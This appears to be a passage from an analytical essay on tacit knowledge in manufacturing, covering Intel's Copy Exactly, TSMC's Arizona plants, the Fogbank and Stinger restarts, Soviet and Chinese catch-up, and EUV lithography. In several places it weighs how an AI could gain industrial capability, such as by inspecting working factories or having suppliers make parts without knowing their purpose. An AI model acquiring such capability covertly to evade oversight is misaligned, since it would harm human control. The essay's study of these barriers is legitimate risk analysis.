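Two new factories started the 0.5-micron process with the same yields as the development line, and all three then improved together. By 1998 Intel considered it routine for a new factory to match the original from its first trial wafer. Mike Splinter, then head of manufacturing, wrote in Intel's journal that the U, the dip and recovery in yields when a process moved to a new factory, had disappeared.

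All of this comes from Intel, which was proud of the method and published no comparison with factories that didn't use it. Intel was also improving its manufacturing in other ways at the time. But transfers got better even though each generation was harder to make than the last.

The method helped engineers find the cause of a subtle problem in the fine metal lines that connect parts of the chip. Because almost everything else was identical, they only had to check the known exceptions and look for copying errors. They soon had two possible causes, and within a week an experiment on test wafers had traced the problem to a typing error in a recipe. Intel's engineers thought this would have taken many weeks under the old approach. If 20 things differ between two factories, a fault has 20 possible single causes and 190 possible pairs of causes, compared with two single causes and one pair if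 only two things differ.

### Copying in place of understanding

Barrett's main difficulty was with his own managers, who each had complete control of their plants and wanted to keep it. Intel had about half a dozen large factories nominally running the same technology, but they used different machines and recipes, and moving a product between them was nearly impossible. When Barrett told the 21 senior manufacturing executives that the factories would become identical, one asked whether they could vote on it. Barrett said they could, but that his vote would outweigh all of theirs.

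Engineers disliked the rule as well. Their training and employers had rewarded them for improving things, and their universities had treated copying as cheating. Barrett told his Stanford eCorner audience that the rule "drives a lot of our people nuts", because they think they should be free to "twist knobs" to suit local conditions. He compared the rule to the way McDonald's makes its French fries taste the same everywhere.

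Nobody knows which of the thousands of details in a chip-making process matter, so nobody can tell a harmless change from a damaging one in advance. An engineer who wants to adjust a setting may well be right that it would help, but copying every detail means nobody has to make that judgement. The engineers at the new factory get the right hose even if they don't know that hoses matter. Bob Harrison could ignore the thin wires on his second laser because he had good judgement about one fairly simple device. Intel did not rely on such judgement when it moved a whole process.

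A factory that uses this method has to give up or postpone improvements that would have suited it, and it copies whatever is wasteful in the original along with what is essential. The method is also useless for developing a new process, because there is nothing yet to copy and engineers need the freedom to try things.

Copy Exactly weakens one argument that tacit knowledge will be a lasting barrier. A second chip factory can benefit from the know-how in the first without anyone understanding it or even putting it into words. An AI that could inspect and measure a working factory could use the same method. If it had only the published literature, it would have nothing to compare its own factory with.

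### TSMC in Arizona

The most closely watched recent transfer is TSMC's to Phoenix, Arizona. The company announced in 2020 that it would build factories in the United States, and planned to start full production at the first one in 2024. Hawkins (2024) reported in *TSMC’s Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan’s in win for U.S. push* that TSMC delayed the start to 2025 because it could not find enough skilled people to install the equipment, and that workers complained about safety and management. TSMC also delayed the second factory from 2026 to 2027 or 2028.

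The first delay turned out to be short. The factory made its first engineering wafers, which are used to test the process, in April 2024. Mass production began in the last quarter of that year, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Arizona project proceeds well but faces water, labor challenges* (2026).

Along with equipment, TSMC sent more than 1,000 engineers from Taiwan to Arizona on three-year assignments. TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026) takes this figure from a Taiwanese magazine. For comparison, the plant had just over 3,000 staff by mid-2026. Arizona already had chip factories, including Intel's, but World Journal's *台積建學徒制、加速培訓訓練模式 打造美人才供應鏈* (2026) reports that local workers' experience was mostly with older kinds of chip. TSMC has since set up paid apprenticeships for technicians, most lasting 18 to 24 months.

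Some of the work takes less time to learn. Associated Press' *Community Colleges Rush to Expand Semiconductor Training as Chips Labor Shortage Looms* (2026) describes a free 12-week college course near Phoenix that prepares students for entry-level jobs. The college designed it after consulting TSMC and Intel. Students practise procedures in virtual reality and then get about 20 hours of hands-on training. Engineers are harder to find. A study reported in The Straits Times' *Growing shortage of high-skilled workers threatens US chip manufacturing revival* (2026) found that government-funded programmes had increased the supply of technicians but hardly affected the shortage of engineers.

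In October 2024 the head of TSMC's American division, Rick Cassidy, reportedly said that the share of usable chips, or yield, was about four percentage points higher in Arizona than at comparable factories in Taiwan. This would be remarkable for a new plant in another country, but the evidence is poor. Hawkins, who reported the figure, got it from someone who had listened to Cassidy's online talk, and TSMC declined to comment on it directly. Cassidy is not reported to have given the yields themselves or named the Taiwanese factories. The plant was still in early production. The company also had a reason to present it as a success, because it was waiting for the American government to finalise $6.6 billion in grants.

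TSMC's later claims are more modest and easier to believe. In July 2026 its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, said that yields in Arizona were "as good as" those at the flagship factory in Taiwan (The Korea Times, *TSMC expects 'strong, multi-year' demand for AI chips*, 2026). This is still the company's own claim, but the plant made a profit of about $514 million in 2025, its first full year of mass production, which would have been difficult with bad yields.

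The Arizona factory had an easier task than a new factory in Taiwan often has, because it was copying a process that TSMC had already mastered. The Business Times' *TSMC eyes smaller tech gap between US and Taiwan chipmaking fabs* put the gap between what TSMC was making in the two places at several years in January 2026. Huang said that even a hurried transfer of the newest technology would take at least a year. In the July interview, which The Korea Times carried, he said that a new process has to start in Taiwan, where the researchers and the factory staff can work closely together, and can move abroad only once it is stable. (Taiwanese officials also want the best technology to stay at home, so the reasons may not be purely technical.)

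By October 2026 TSMC had finished building its second Arizona factory and was installing the equipment. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) puts volume production in the third quarter of 2027, at the early end of the range TSMC gave after the delays. The company seems to be getting faster at building abroad. Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026), citing a Taiwanese newspaper, reports that overseas construction now takes four or five quarters, down from about six, and that the first Arizona factory took up to three years.

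Costs have been harder to match than yields. TSMC expects its overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and perhaps three or four in later years, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！營收、獲利單季新高 德州擴廠有新進展* (2026). Some of the extra cost may come from know-how held outside the company, since TSMC would like its Taiwanese suppliers of chemicals and equipment to follow it to Arizona. But higher wages and building costs would reduce the margin even if all the know-how had moved.

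### What the owner contributed

TSMC took about four years to go from announcing its American project to mass production, and most of that time was spent on construction. Intel's later factories matched the original factory's yields from the start. A company that wants to move its chip-making know-how to a new site can therefore do so within a few years, and sometimes much faster.

In both cases the owner provided a working factory to copy and engineers who had run it. Both companies could also buy the same machines from the same suppliers. Someone who stole TSMC's recipes would have none of this, so we can't tell from either case how long they would need. China's efforts to make advanced chips without the owners' help are better evidence of that.

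Companies that have the know-how can also refuse to share it. In October 2026 TSMC was discussing whether to use part of Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory in Texas. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that TSMC would have to run any factory involved. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) explains this as a way to control production. Musk intends to run Terafab independently, with a first test chip in mid-2027 and volume production in the second half of 2028, though he told investors that these dates were very uncertain. If he goes ahead without TSMC, Terafab will show how quickly a well-funded newcomer can learn to make advanced chips, although it will still be able to hire engineers who have done it before.

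## Restarting technologies that had been discontinued

Intel and TSMC copied factories that were still running. Sometimes a government or company instead wants to restart production years after it stopped, when the drawings survive but the workers have left and the plant may be gone. Such a restart is a kind of natural experiment that tests how much the documents leave out. If the documents contained everything that mattered, a restart would take only money and building time.

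Delays caused by supplier closures, new safety rules or management errors can easily be mistaken for lost know-how. Restarts are also a milder test than the uninvention that MacKenzie and Spinardi imagined, because some of the original workers are usually still alive.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The United States made it in the 1980s, stopped in the 1990s and then dismantled the factory, keeping only a pilot plant that could make small quantities. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76, a submarine-launched warhead, and needed more Fogbank.

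The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that NNSA had kept few records of how it made Fogbank, and that almost all the staff who knew had retired or left. NNSA recognised the risk at the start, so it planned to open a new plant in March 2005, which allowed two years to relearn the process. Until then it would experiment in the pilot plant and develop a substitute that was easier to make.

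NNSA did none of this properly. The new plant opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules. NNSA moved money away from the pilot plant after 2003, although some later work there showed that certain techniques strongly affected product quality. It dropped the substitute almost at once because it was confident that, having made Fogbank before, it could make it again. NNSA had warned in its own review of another warhead programme that this assumption is often wrong.

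In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems in its final batches. An emergency effort called Code Blue failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went on fixing the production problems, $23 million on the substitute, which NNSA had revived, and $24 million on keeping the warhead assembly plant on standby. (A total of $92 million that sometimes appears counts the substitute twice.)

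Lost know-how explains only part of the delay. The plant started work around spring 2006, and NNSA had been producing Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). Relearning the process therefore took about two years, as planned. The programme was late mainly because the plant started late. The Center similarly thinks that poor management mattered at least as much as the material.

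Los Alamos explained the technical fault in a 2009 article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained", which Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* recommends. The old process had left an impurity in the material that turned out to be essential. The original workers had never noticed this, so they could not have written it down, and bringing them all out of retirement would not have helped. Intel's rule of copying everything might well have preserved the impurity, much as copying a working TEA laser preserved its short top lead, but NNSA no longer had a factory to copy.

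NNSA denied in August 2009 that it had lost the recipe for Fogbank. It admitted that retirements had made the work harder, but said that any new plant for such a complex material would have had problems. It also said that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. NNSA's denial is compatible with GAO's account if NNSA still had the recipe as the original workers understood it, because they hadn't fully understood it.

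Both sides in the political argument over a new type of warhead also had reasons to interpret the episode their own way. Supporters cited Fogbank as evidence that the country could not maintain its old warheads forever. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, which wants eventual disarmament, replied that NNSA had only needed to make Fogbank production a priority.

NNSA got around a similar gap in another programme without recovering the know-how. The B61 bomb needed a plastic that NNSA no longer manufactured. The old plastic did not work under certain conditions, so NNSA tried to develop a better one, but it ran $11 million over budget and could not produce the new plastic. Military commanders then reviewed the 1960s requirement and decided they no longer needed it, so NNSA reused old plastic from retired bombs.

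### The F-1 rocket engine

NASA kept the plans for the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the Moon, though a popular story says they were lost. The drawings survive on microfilm, but they do not fully describe the five F-1 engines in each rocket's first stage. Workers did much of the welding and fitting by hand and made adjustments that were never added to the drawings.

In 2012 and 2013, NASA was developing a new heavy rocket and wanted to learn from the F-1 engine. According to Physics Today's *NASA tests Saturn V engine parts* (2013), engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center collected parts from museums and displays, including the Smithsonian. Some of the engineers were very young. The agency's press release, reprinted in SpaceRef's *NASA Engineers Resurrect And Test Mighty F-1 Engine Gas Generator* (2013), describes an imaginary engineer who has seen diagrams of the engine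 and old videos of launches, and who takes an engine apart to find out how it works.

An F-1 has more than 400 major parts, and the engineers worried about reassembling it correctly. They had the outside of the engine scanned first, then each part as it came off. 3D Systems' *NASA achieves precise 3D reconstruction of the Apollo F‑1 engine* says the blueprints were incomplete and the scans bridged "the gap between drawings and reality", though the company was advertising its scanning products and had a motive to make the gap sound large. *Blast from the Past* adds that the engineers used scans of the gas generator, which powers the engine's fuel and oxygen pumps, to see how they might make some parts more cheaply with modern methods.

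In January 2013 the engineers fired a refurbished gas generator. NASA's *F-1 Engine at the Marshall Center* explains that modern instruments recorded data nobody had collected in the 1960s, in a form better suited to computer models. So the new team learned things about the generator that its original builders had not known.

However, the test involved one component, and most of that component was the original builders' work. It showed that engineers who had never built an F-1 could restore and run part of one, which is much easier than manufacturing the whole engine. NASA later fired a 3D-printed gas generator on the same test stands, but said much was still unknown about whether printed parts would be reliable enough for rockets carrying people. A scan also records only a part's shape, not the order in which a welder made the joints or whether a small deviation from the drawing was a deliberate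 correction or an accident.

### Astute submarines

Britain's problem with the Astute-class submarines was a lack of recent practice, not a lack of plans. The shipyard at Barrow had built nearly all the country's nuclear submarines and at its peak employed more than 13,000 people. By the time the government signed the contract for the first three Astutes in March 1997, employment had fallen to about 3,000, and almost 20 years had passed since the previous class was designed.

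According to a 2011 study by the research organisation RAND for Britain's Ministry of Defence, the programme was more than three years late by August 2002. By 2009 the estimated cost was £1.35 billion, or 53%, above the original contract price, and the first boat, HMS *Astute*, was 57 months late. It joined the navy in August 2010.

The yard had designed and built surface ships during the gap, which kept some of its people employed but did not maintain their submarine skills. It had lost much of its knowledge of how to plan a submarine's construction and check the quality of the work. Many suppliers had left the business, so parts that the designers had expected to reuse from older submarines were no longer available. By the time Barrow came to test *Astute*, it had not tested a nuclear submarine for about ten years, and had not tested the first of a new class for about 17.

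Three-dimensional design software increased the cost, though the ministry had expected savings. The software needed extensive modification before anyone could use it for submarines, and few designers in Britain had experience with it. It eventually produced very detailed drawings that specified the steps for building each section. The craftsmen at Barrow were used to drawings with little detail, and had relied on years of experience to decide how to build what the drawings showed. At first the extra detail caused confusion and further delay.

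In 2003 the ministry got help from Electric Boat, an American company that had kept building submarines. About 100 of its designers and managers took part, roughly a dozen at Barrow and the rest in the United States over a secure data link. They set up the design software, produced detailed drawings and taught the yard to fit out hull sections standing on end. One eventually became director of the whole project at Barrow. The Electric Boat staff had not worked on earlier British submarines, so they contributed general skill in designing and building submarines, which most of them could supply remotely.

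Much of the £1.35 billion overrun had causes other than lost skill, though RAND does not separate the costs. The government had given responsibility for the design to a company that had never designed a submarine, and had cut its own staff at the yard from 50 to four. The yard changed owners three times in under five years. Managers started construction with very little of the design complete, which led to expensive rework later.

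The study criticised the ministry for failing to allow time and money to rebuild the skills, but it did not conclude that Britain should have avoided the gap at any cost. The U.S. Naval Institute (2012) recommends that navies document lessons from each programme and use them in the next, because skills decay unless somebody maintains them. But documenting the lessons may not be enough, since RAND found that people had learned some of them before and then forgotten or ignored them.

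### Stinger missiles

The Stinger is a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States sent Ukraine nearly 2,000 from its own stocks and needed to replace them. The US Army ordered 1,700 that May, but the Pentagon did not expect delivery until 2026, according to TurDef's *Raytheon Asks Retirees Assistance to Restart Stinger Production*.

Raytheon brought back retired engineers to teach its staff how to build the Stinger missile from blueprints drawn up in the late 1970s (Defense One, *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production*, 2023). Wes Kremer, Raytheon's president, said some of them were in their 70s. He also said the company was pulling test equipment out of warehouses and "blowing the spider webs off" it (quoted in Popular Science, *Raytheon asks retirees for help making new Stinger anti-air missiles*).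 He expected the restart to take about 30 months, mostly to set up the factory and train people.

Some of the delay came from unavailable parts rather than lost skill. The Defense Department had not bought a Stinger for about 18 years, and Selinger reports in *Increasing Stinger missile production will take time, Raytheon CEO says* that some components were no longer on sale. A retired engineer can explain how to fit a part, but if nobody makes that part, somebody still has to find or design a replacement.

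The break in Stinger production was less complete than Kremer's statement that the missile had been "out of production for 20 years" suggests. According to L3Harris (2024), workers at one plant made about 9,000 flight motors and 2,000 launch motors for the missile between 2007 and 2024, for foreign customers and to extend the life of American stocks. The U.S. Army's *Stinger upgrade to increase service life, capabilities* describes a separate project to take apart and upgrade about 2,000 old missiles, with work due to continue through 2016. This work probably preserved a good deal of know-how. A factory that stopped completely and lost know-how as fast as Benkard estimated Lockheed did would have almost none left after 20 years.

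### What each restart used

| Restart | Documents | Surviving hardware | Experienced people | New tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | Few production records | Pilot plant and existing warheads | Almost none left | Analysis of the material |
| F-1 gas generator | Drawings that did not fully match the engines | Whole engines | Mostly newcomers | 3D scanning, modern sensors |
| Astute | Designs of earlier submarines | Submarines in service | A reduced workforce, then about 100 people from Electric Boat | 3D design software |
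| Stinger | Blueprints from the late 1970s | Old missiles and test equipment | Retired engineers | Replacements for obsolete parts |

None of the four restarts relied on documents alone. That doesn't prove the documents were inadequate, because a manager with a deadline will use whatever help is available. But the Fogbank records were not enough, because they omitted something that nobody knew.

Surviving hardware can make up for missing documents when it shows traces of the missing detail. An undocumented adjustment to an F-1 part changed its shape, which a scanner could measure, and a chemist could find the impurity in old Fogbank. In both cases, instruments supplied knowledge that the original workers had not recorded or had never had. An AI with the right instruments could therefore learn from surviving parts as well as from a working factory.

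Hardware helps much less when the missing know-how is about organising the work. Barrow's managers could inspect finished British submarines, but they could not learn from them in what order to build the sections or how to keep thousands of workers from getting in each other's way. For that, they needed people who had recently done it.

These cases probably make restarts look harder than they usually are, because auditors and journalists pay most attention to programmes in trouble. NNSA had been making Fogbank successfully for almost a year when GAO published the report on its earlier failure. NNSA announced the success in June 2009, but a newspaper article that summer used the Fogbank problems to cast doubt on the refurbishment programme without mentioning that they had been solved. A company that restarts an old product on schedule has little reason to publish how it did so. But the record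 also omits restarts that nobody attempted because they looked too difficult or because a substitute was good enough, and counting those would make lost know-how look more serious.

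## How fast states have caught up in industry

Barrow and Raytheon were recovering lost abilities. A country that enters an industry for the first time has to learn from foreigners, who may be willing to teach it, only sell it machines, or try to keep it out. Past cases give a rough idea of how long a determined state needs to catch up and what shortens the time.

### The Soviet copy of the B-29

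In 1944 several American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East, and the Soviet government kept them. In mid-1945 Stalin ordered the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew about two years later, on 19 May 1947, and entered service in 1949. Soviet factories built 847 of them.

Boeing had also needed about two years from its 1940 contract to the B-29's first flight, so Tupolev's team was no faster than Boeing, even with a finished aircraft to copy. The Soviet bomb designers were in much the same position with their stolen documents. But Tupolev's engineers could see that the design worked, which Boeing's could not be sure of in 1940.

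Tupolev's engineers could not copy every part of the B-29 exactly, because American sheet aluminium was sized in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet in millimetres. If a part called for sheet a sixteenth of an inch thick (1.59 mm) and a factory could get only 1.5 mm or 2 mm, it had to choose between a panel about 6% thinner and one 26% heavier. The engineers therefore had to rework the strength calculations and accept smaller safety margins in places, while other factories learned to make alloys and materials that were new to the Soviet Union. The prototype weighed only about 1% more than a B-29. Intel could copy a factory without understanding it because it could buy identical machines and materials, but Tupolev's team, which could not, had to understand the aircraft well enough to know which changes were safe.

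The team also had an engine already. Soviet factories had made an American Wright engine under licence in the 1930s, at first from imported kits, and had built more than 13,000 of them. Over several generations, Soviet designers developed it into the engine that powered the Tu-4. Other Soviet industries had also learned from foreigners. *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* uses records of more than 5,000 North American specialists who came to Karelia, in the north-west, under a single recruitment scheme between the wars. So the two years spent on the Tu-4 followed a decade or more of learning with foreign help.

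### Soviet machines and Soviet training in China

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to build copies of whole Soviet factories in China, in a programme called the 156 Projects. The programme was worth about 45% of China's GDP in 1949. Each factory was supposed to receive modern machines, their blueprints, and Soviet experts who would train its engineers, supervisors and skilled technicians for about three years.

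The programme ran late. Fires and floods in the Soviet Union destroyed equipment meant for China. Some of the machines were so new that the Soviet experts had to learn to use them before they could teach anyone, and their translators took longer than expected to learn Chinese. Then the two governments fell out, and in July 1960 the Soviet Union suddenly withdrew its experts and stopped sending equipment.

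*Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) uses this interruption to separate the effects of the machines and the training. It follows 304 steel plants for about 40 years. When the programme stopped, 98 plants had received both machines and training, 91 only machines, and 115 neither, so this last group was still using old Chinese equipment. Before the transfers, the three groups had similar output, productivity and staff, and were improving at similar rates. Which plants got help in time seems to have depended mostly on accidents.

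Three of the plants were meant to copy the same furnace plant in Volgograd. Baotou got its furnace and the trainers. Tangshan got its furnace, but the trainers had to go home before reaching it. Taiyuan got neither, because a fire destroyed its furnace. A foreign expert who visited in the early 1960s found that Baotou checked quality systematically and made good steel. At Tangshan he saw workers copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of what they made.

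Across all the plants, new machines alone raised output only temporarily. For the first two years, plants with new machines produced no more than plants that had received nothing. After seven years they produced 12% more, but the advantage then shrank, and after 20 years Giorcelli and Li could no longer detect it. Plants that also received training produced 7.9% more than the machines-only plants after two years, 19.1% more after 20 years and 48.7% more after 40. They used about the same number of workers and similar amounts of coke and iron.

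The gap kept growing because the trained plants kept improving. The Soviet experts had taught a sampling method that cut the time to test the chemistry of molten iron from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct problems during production. They had also taught routine maintenance and encouraged the plants to set up research laboratories. In the 1960s steelmakers abroad switched to a better process that blows oxygen through molten iron. China was largely cut off from foreign technology at the time, but the trained plants developed the process themselves. The machines-only plants were no more likely to use it than plants that had received nothing.

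The trainers taught a good deal that was already in textbooks, including mathematics, chemistry and statistics, so the study doesn't show that their tacit knowledge was worth more than the machines. Giorcelli and Li cannot tell whether Chinese engineers with the right books would have done as well. Nor can they tell what training could do alone, because no plant received training without machines. Managers in China's planned economy also had weak incentives to become more efficient, and a competitive firm without trainers might have worked harder to learn the same things. Still, the machines-only plants had modern equipment, its blueprints and decades of practice, and most of them apparently did not catch up.

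### Technical books in Meiji Japan

The best evidence for the importance of written knowledge comes from Japan, where a reforming government took power in the Meiji Restoration of 1868. Japan went from exporting mainly unprocessed goods to specialising in manufactured exports in under fifteen years, according to Marginal Revolution's *Not Lost In Translation* (2024). During this period the government paid for a huge effort to translate Western technical knowledge. Translators often had to invent words first, because Japanese had none for many of the machines and ideas.

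In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2024) tested whether countries needed technical knowledge in their own language to absorb new industrial technologies. If they did, translation should have helped most in industries where there was a lot to learn from the West. Japanese productivity grew faster in those industries, but only after the government had codified as much technical knowledge as was available in Germany in 1870. Juhász and colleagues also found that, around the world, countries and colonies with access to codified technical knowledge shifted towards the industries that could use it, while others did not.

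The timing matters because Japan had opened ports to foreign trade about a decade before the Restoration, so its businesses could buy foreign machines well before they could read much about them. But the government was also hiring foreign engineers, sending students abroad and building schools and railways, all of which could have helped the same industries. A government able to organise so much translation was probably good at other things too. The colonies help answer this objection, because a colony that used English or French could get access to technical books without an energetic government of its own.

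The Japanese and Chinese results are compatible. Tangshan had blueprints but too few people who could understand them, and much of the Soviet training taught the knowledge needed to use them. Japan taught its engineers that knowledge partly through books. A modern language model can already read technical literature in every major language, so it starts with the advantage that Meiji Japan had to create and is unlikely to gain it a second time.

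### Fast and slow industries in China

China has caught up much faster in some modern industries than in others. In electric cars and batteries, China took about 15 years from around 2009, when the government began a large subsidy programme. CATL, founded in 2011, became the world's largest maker of electric-car batteries in 2017. BYD, which began by making phone batteries, sold more fully electric cars than Tesla in 2025.

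Chinese carmakers could hire foreign engineers, work with foreign companies in joint ventures, and buy competitors' cars to take apart. They also benefited from the switch to electric cars, which don't need the petrol engines and gearboxes that gave older carmakers their great advantage. China therefore didn't have to close the whole gap in know-how, so 15 years is probably too low an estimate for catching up with an established industry whose technology isn't changing.

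Jet engines have taken much longer. China began developing a modern fighter engine, the WS-10, in the 1980s, but it only came into regular use around 2010 and was unreliable at first. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from CFM International, an American-French joint venture. Chinese airlines had been operating foreign jet engines for decades by then, so lack of access to working examples was not the main problem.

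An engineer can learn little about how a jet engine was made by examining it. The hottest turbine blades work in gas above the melting point of their metal. They survive because the maker controls how the metal crystallises and builds narrow channels for cooling air into the blade. Someone who cuts a blade open can measure its shape and composition, but must still work out how to cast it without too many defects. Carmakers can learn from a mistake in weeks, but engine makers need longer because an engine that runs well for a day may still wear out far too early.

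### The lithography prototype

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography may be the hardest technology that China is trying to copy. Lithography machines use light to print circuits on wafers, and EUV machines can print the finest patterns. They fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second to produce the light, then focus it with mirrors that take months to make. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier. Because of export restrictions, it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

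Reuters reported in *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. Former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025 by reverse-engineering the company's machines and using parts from older ones. The prototype produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. It was also many times larger than an ASML machine, and its optics were much worse than those the German company Zeiss makes for ASML. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

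Most of these details come from two people whom Reuters did not name. Later evidence makes the story more believable but does not confirm that the Shenzhen machine works as described. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said publicly that China was developing EUV equipment, but gave no date, according to *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026). The same month a start-up called Landau Flint showed a prototype EUV light source at a Shanghai trade fair. *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026) gives the output of one of the company's light sources as just over 15 watts, whereas commercial machines need hundreds. Staff at the fair said series production was three to five years away.

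Western suppliers think the gap is still large. In September 2026 a Zeiss executive put China about 15 years behind in EUV, according to Rahmoune's *Machine EUV* (2026). In November ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that the lack of EUV machines left China's advanced chip technology 10 to 15 years behind, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远* (2026). Both companies have a commercial interest in how governments see Chinese competition. Their figures also describe how far behind China is today, and catching up could take less time because a latecomer that knows which approach worked can skip the ones that failed.

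ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips came out 18 years later, in 2019. People close to the Chinese project hope to take five years, but their target is a first working chip, so the two periods are not directly comparable. In The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*, Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean expert on EUV, said that China could plausibly demonstrate a machine once but was unlikely to have one fit for mass production within ten years. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer, told Reuters he had no doubt that China could do it eventually.

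China has made more progress with the previous technology, immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, which shines light through a layer of water. The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026) cited a source who said in July 2026 that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun mass production. The company reportedly planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines still needed more testing and were far from matching those of ASML, which had been selling immersion machines for about 20 years.

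Huawei is also trying to reduce its need for EUV by stacking layers of circuits on a chip and shortening the paths between them. It hopes that by 2031 its chips will hold as many transistors as those made with a conventional 1.4-nanometre process, which requires EUV. Jacobs notes in *Huawei says it can build 1.4nm chips without ASML's most advanced machines* that Huawei has published no independent data comparing its newest designs with competitors', and that stacked circuits trap heat.

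### Comparing the cases

| Case | Years to catch up | Access to experts | Access to machines | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet B-29 copy | About 2 to first flight, 4 to service | None from Boeing, but experienced Soviet designers | Complete aircraft | Small compared with the B-29 |
| Soviet-aided steel plants in China | 2 before training raised output, decades of further gains | Soviet trainers at about a third of plants | Soviet machines at nearly two-thirds | Machines-only plants far behind trained ones after 40 years |
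| Meiji Japan | Under 15 to specialise in manufactured exports | Foreign engineers and teachers | Available to buy | Still behind the leading Western economies |
| Chinese electric cars and batteries | About 15 | Open hiring and joint ventures | Available to buy | None in volume |
| Chinese jet engines | More than 20 for a fighter engine | Limited | Foreign engines in use | Airliner still relied on foreign engines in 2023 |
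| Chinese EUV lithography | About 6 to a prototype | Former ASML engineers, hired secretly | Parts from older machines | 10 to 15 years, according to Western suppliers |

The dates in the table mark different achievements, so they can't be used to calculate an average catch-up time. The cases also differ in more than know-how, and three other explanations could account for part of the pattern.

Money helps, but it doesn't guarantee success. Ahn points out that Nikon and Canon, which used to dominate lithography, never mastered EUV. Both were rich, and neither faced the restrictions that China does. But they may have decided that a second supplier would never earn back the cost. A government that wants independence at any price might continue even if it expected to lose money.

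Market size helps explain why catching up was faster in electric cars. ASML delivered only 44 EUV machines in 2025 and expected to deliver about 65 in 2026, according to 快科技. If the Shanghai company makes the 25 DUV machines it plans by the end of 2027, its cumulative output will have doubled fewer than five times since the first machine. A carmaker's cumulative output doubles about 20 times over its first million cars, which gives it far more chances to find and correct mistakes. But China also has a huge market for airliners and has not quickly developed a competitive engine for them.

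Export controls have slowed China's work on EUV, as Reuters' sources admit. They explain less about its slow progress in making immersion DUV machines, because China could buy many of those. Chinese chip factories had an estimated 343 by early 2026, according to 세계일보's *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까?* (2026), but owning the machines did not quickly enable Chinese companies to make them. One reason may be that customers who could buy from ASML had little motive to wait for a worse Chinese machine. Fouquet makes this argument, and ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said that tighter American restrictions would speed up Chinese development (Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). Both men had an interest in saying so, because ASML expected about 20% of its 2026 sales to come from China, but the argument is plausible.

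### Learning without open access to people

The Shenzhen project could not hire openly, so it secretly recruited Chinese-born engineers who had recently retired from ASML, and it gave them false names. It sometimes bought parts through intermediary companies so that sellers would not know the real customer. Reuters' sources thought that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

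About 100 recent graduates also take lithography components apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, and they get a bonus if they succeed. The recordings should preserve what each graduate works out, and could also be used to train an AI system. However, Huawei keeps its chip teams isolated from one another for secrecy, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks this kind of isolation held back covert weapons programmes.

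A learner that could not hire experts, even secretly, would be closer to Tupolev's team, which had a B-29 but nobody from Boeing. The steel plants that received only machines were in a similar position, with Soviet furnaces but no Soviet trainers. Tupolev's team succeeded in two years, while the steel plants lost their early advantage. The most obvious difference is that Tupolev had access to experienced bomber designers and to factories that already built bombers.

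An AI that has absorbed the technical literature would have much of what the Soviet trainers taught in the classroom. It would not have Tupolev's factories and suppliers, so it would have to pay to use someone else's. Ordinary suppliers might well agree to make parts without knowing what they were for. They would be much less help with a component like an EUV mirror, which hardly anyone knows how to make.

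## Factories that automated too much

An AI that had its own factory might try to run it with hardly any workers. Car makers have already tried to replace much of their workforce with machines, most famously General Motors (GM) in the 1980s and Tesla in 2017. Both ran into trouble, partly because assembly workers do more than what is in their job descriptions.

### What the plan leaves out

Assembly work varies more than its plan, in which a worker fits the same part in the same place about once a minute. Parts vary from batch to batch, tools wear down, and components that the planning software lists as delivered are missing from the shelf. Experienced workers deal with much of this without reporting it. They feel a rough edge as they pick up a part, or notice that a machine sounds wrong before it breaks down. They distrust a sensor whose reading never changes. One worker described a conveyor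 switch that sometimes sticks because it has no room to spring back. Workers loosen it with a spanner, move it a millimetre and carry on, because fetching an electrician would take too long.

These repairs rarely appear in the records because the line never stopped. A manager who looks only at the records may conclude that the station doesn't need experienced workers.

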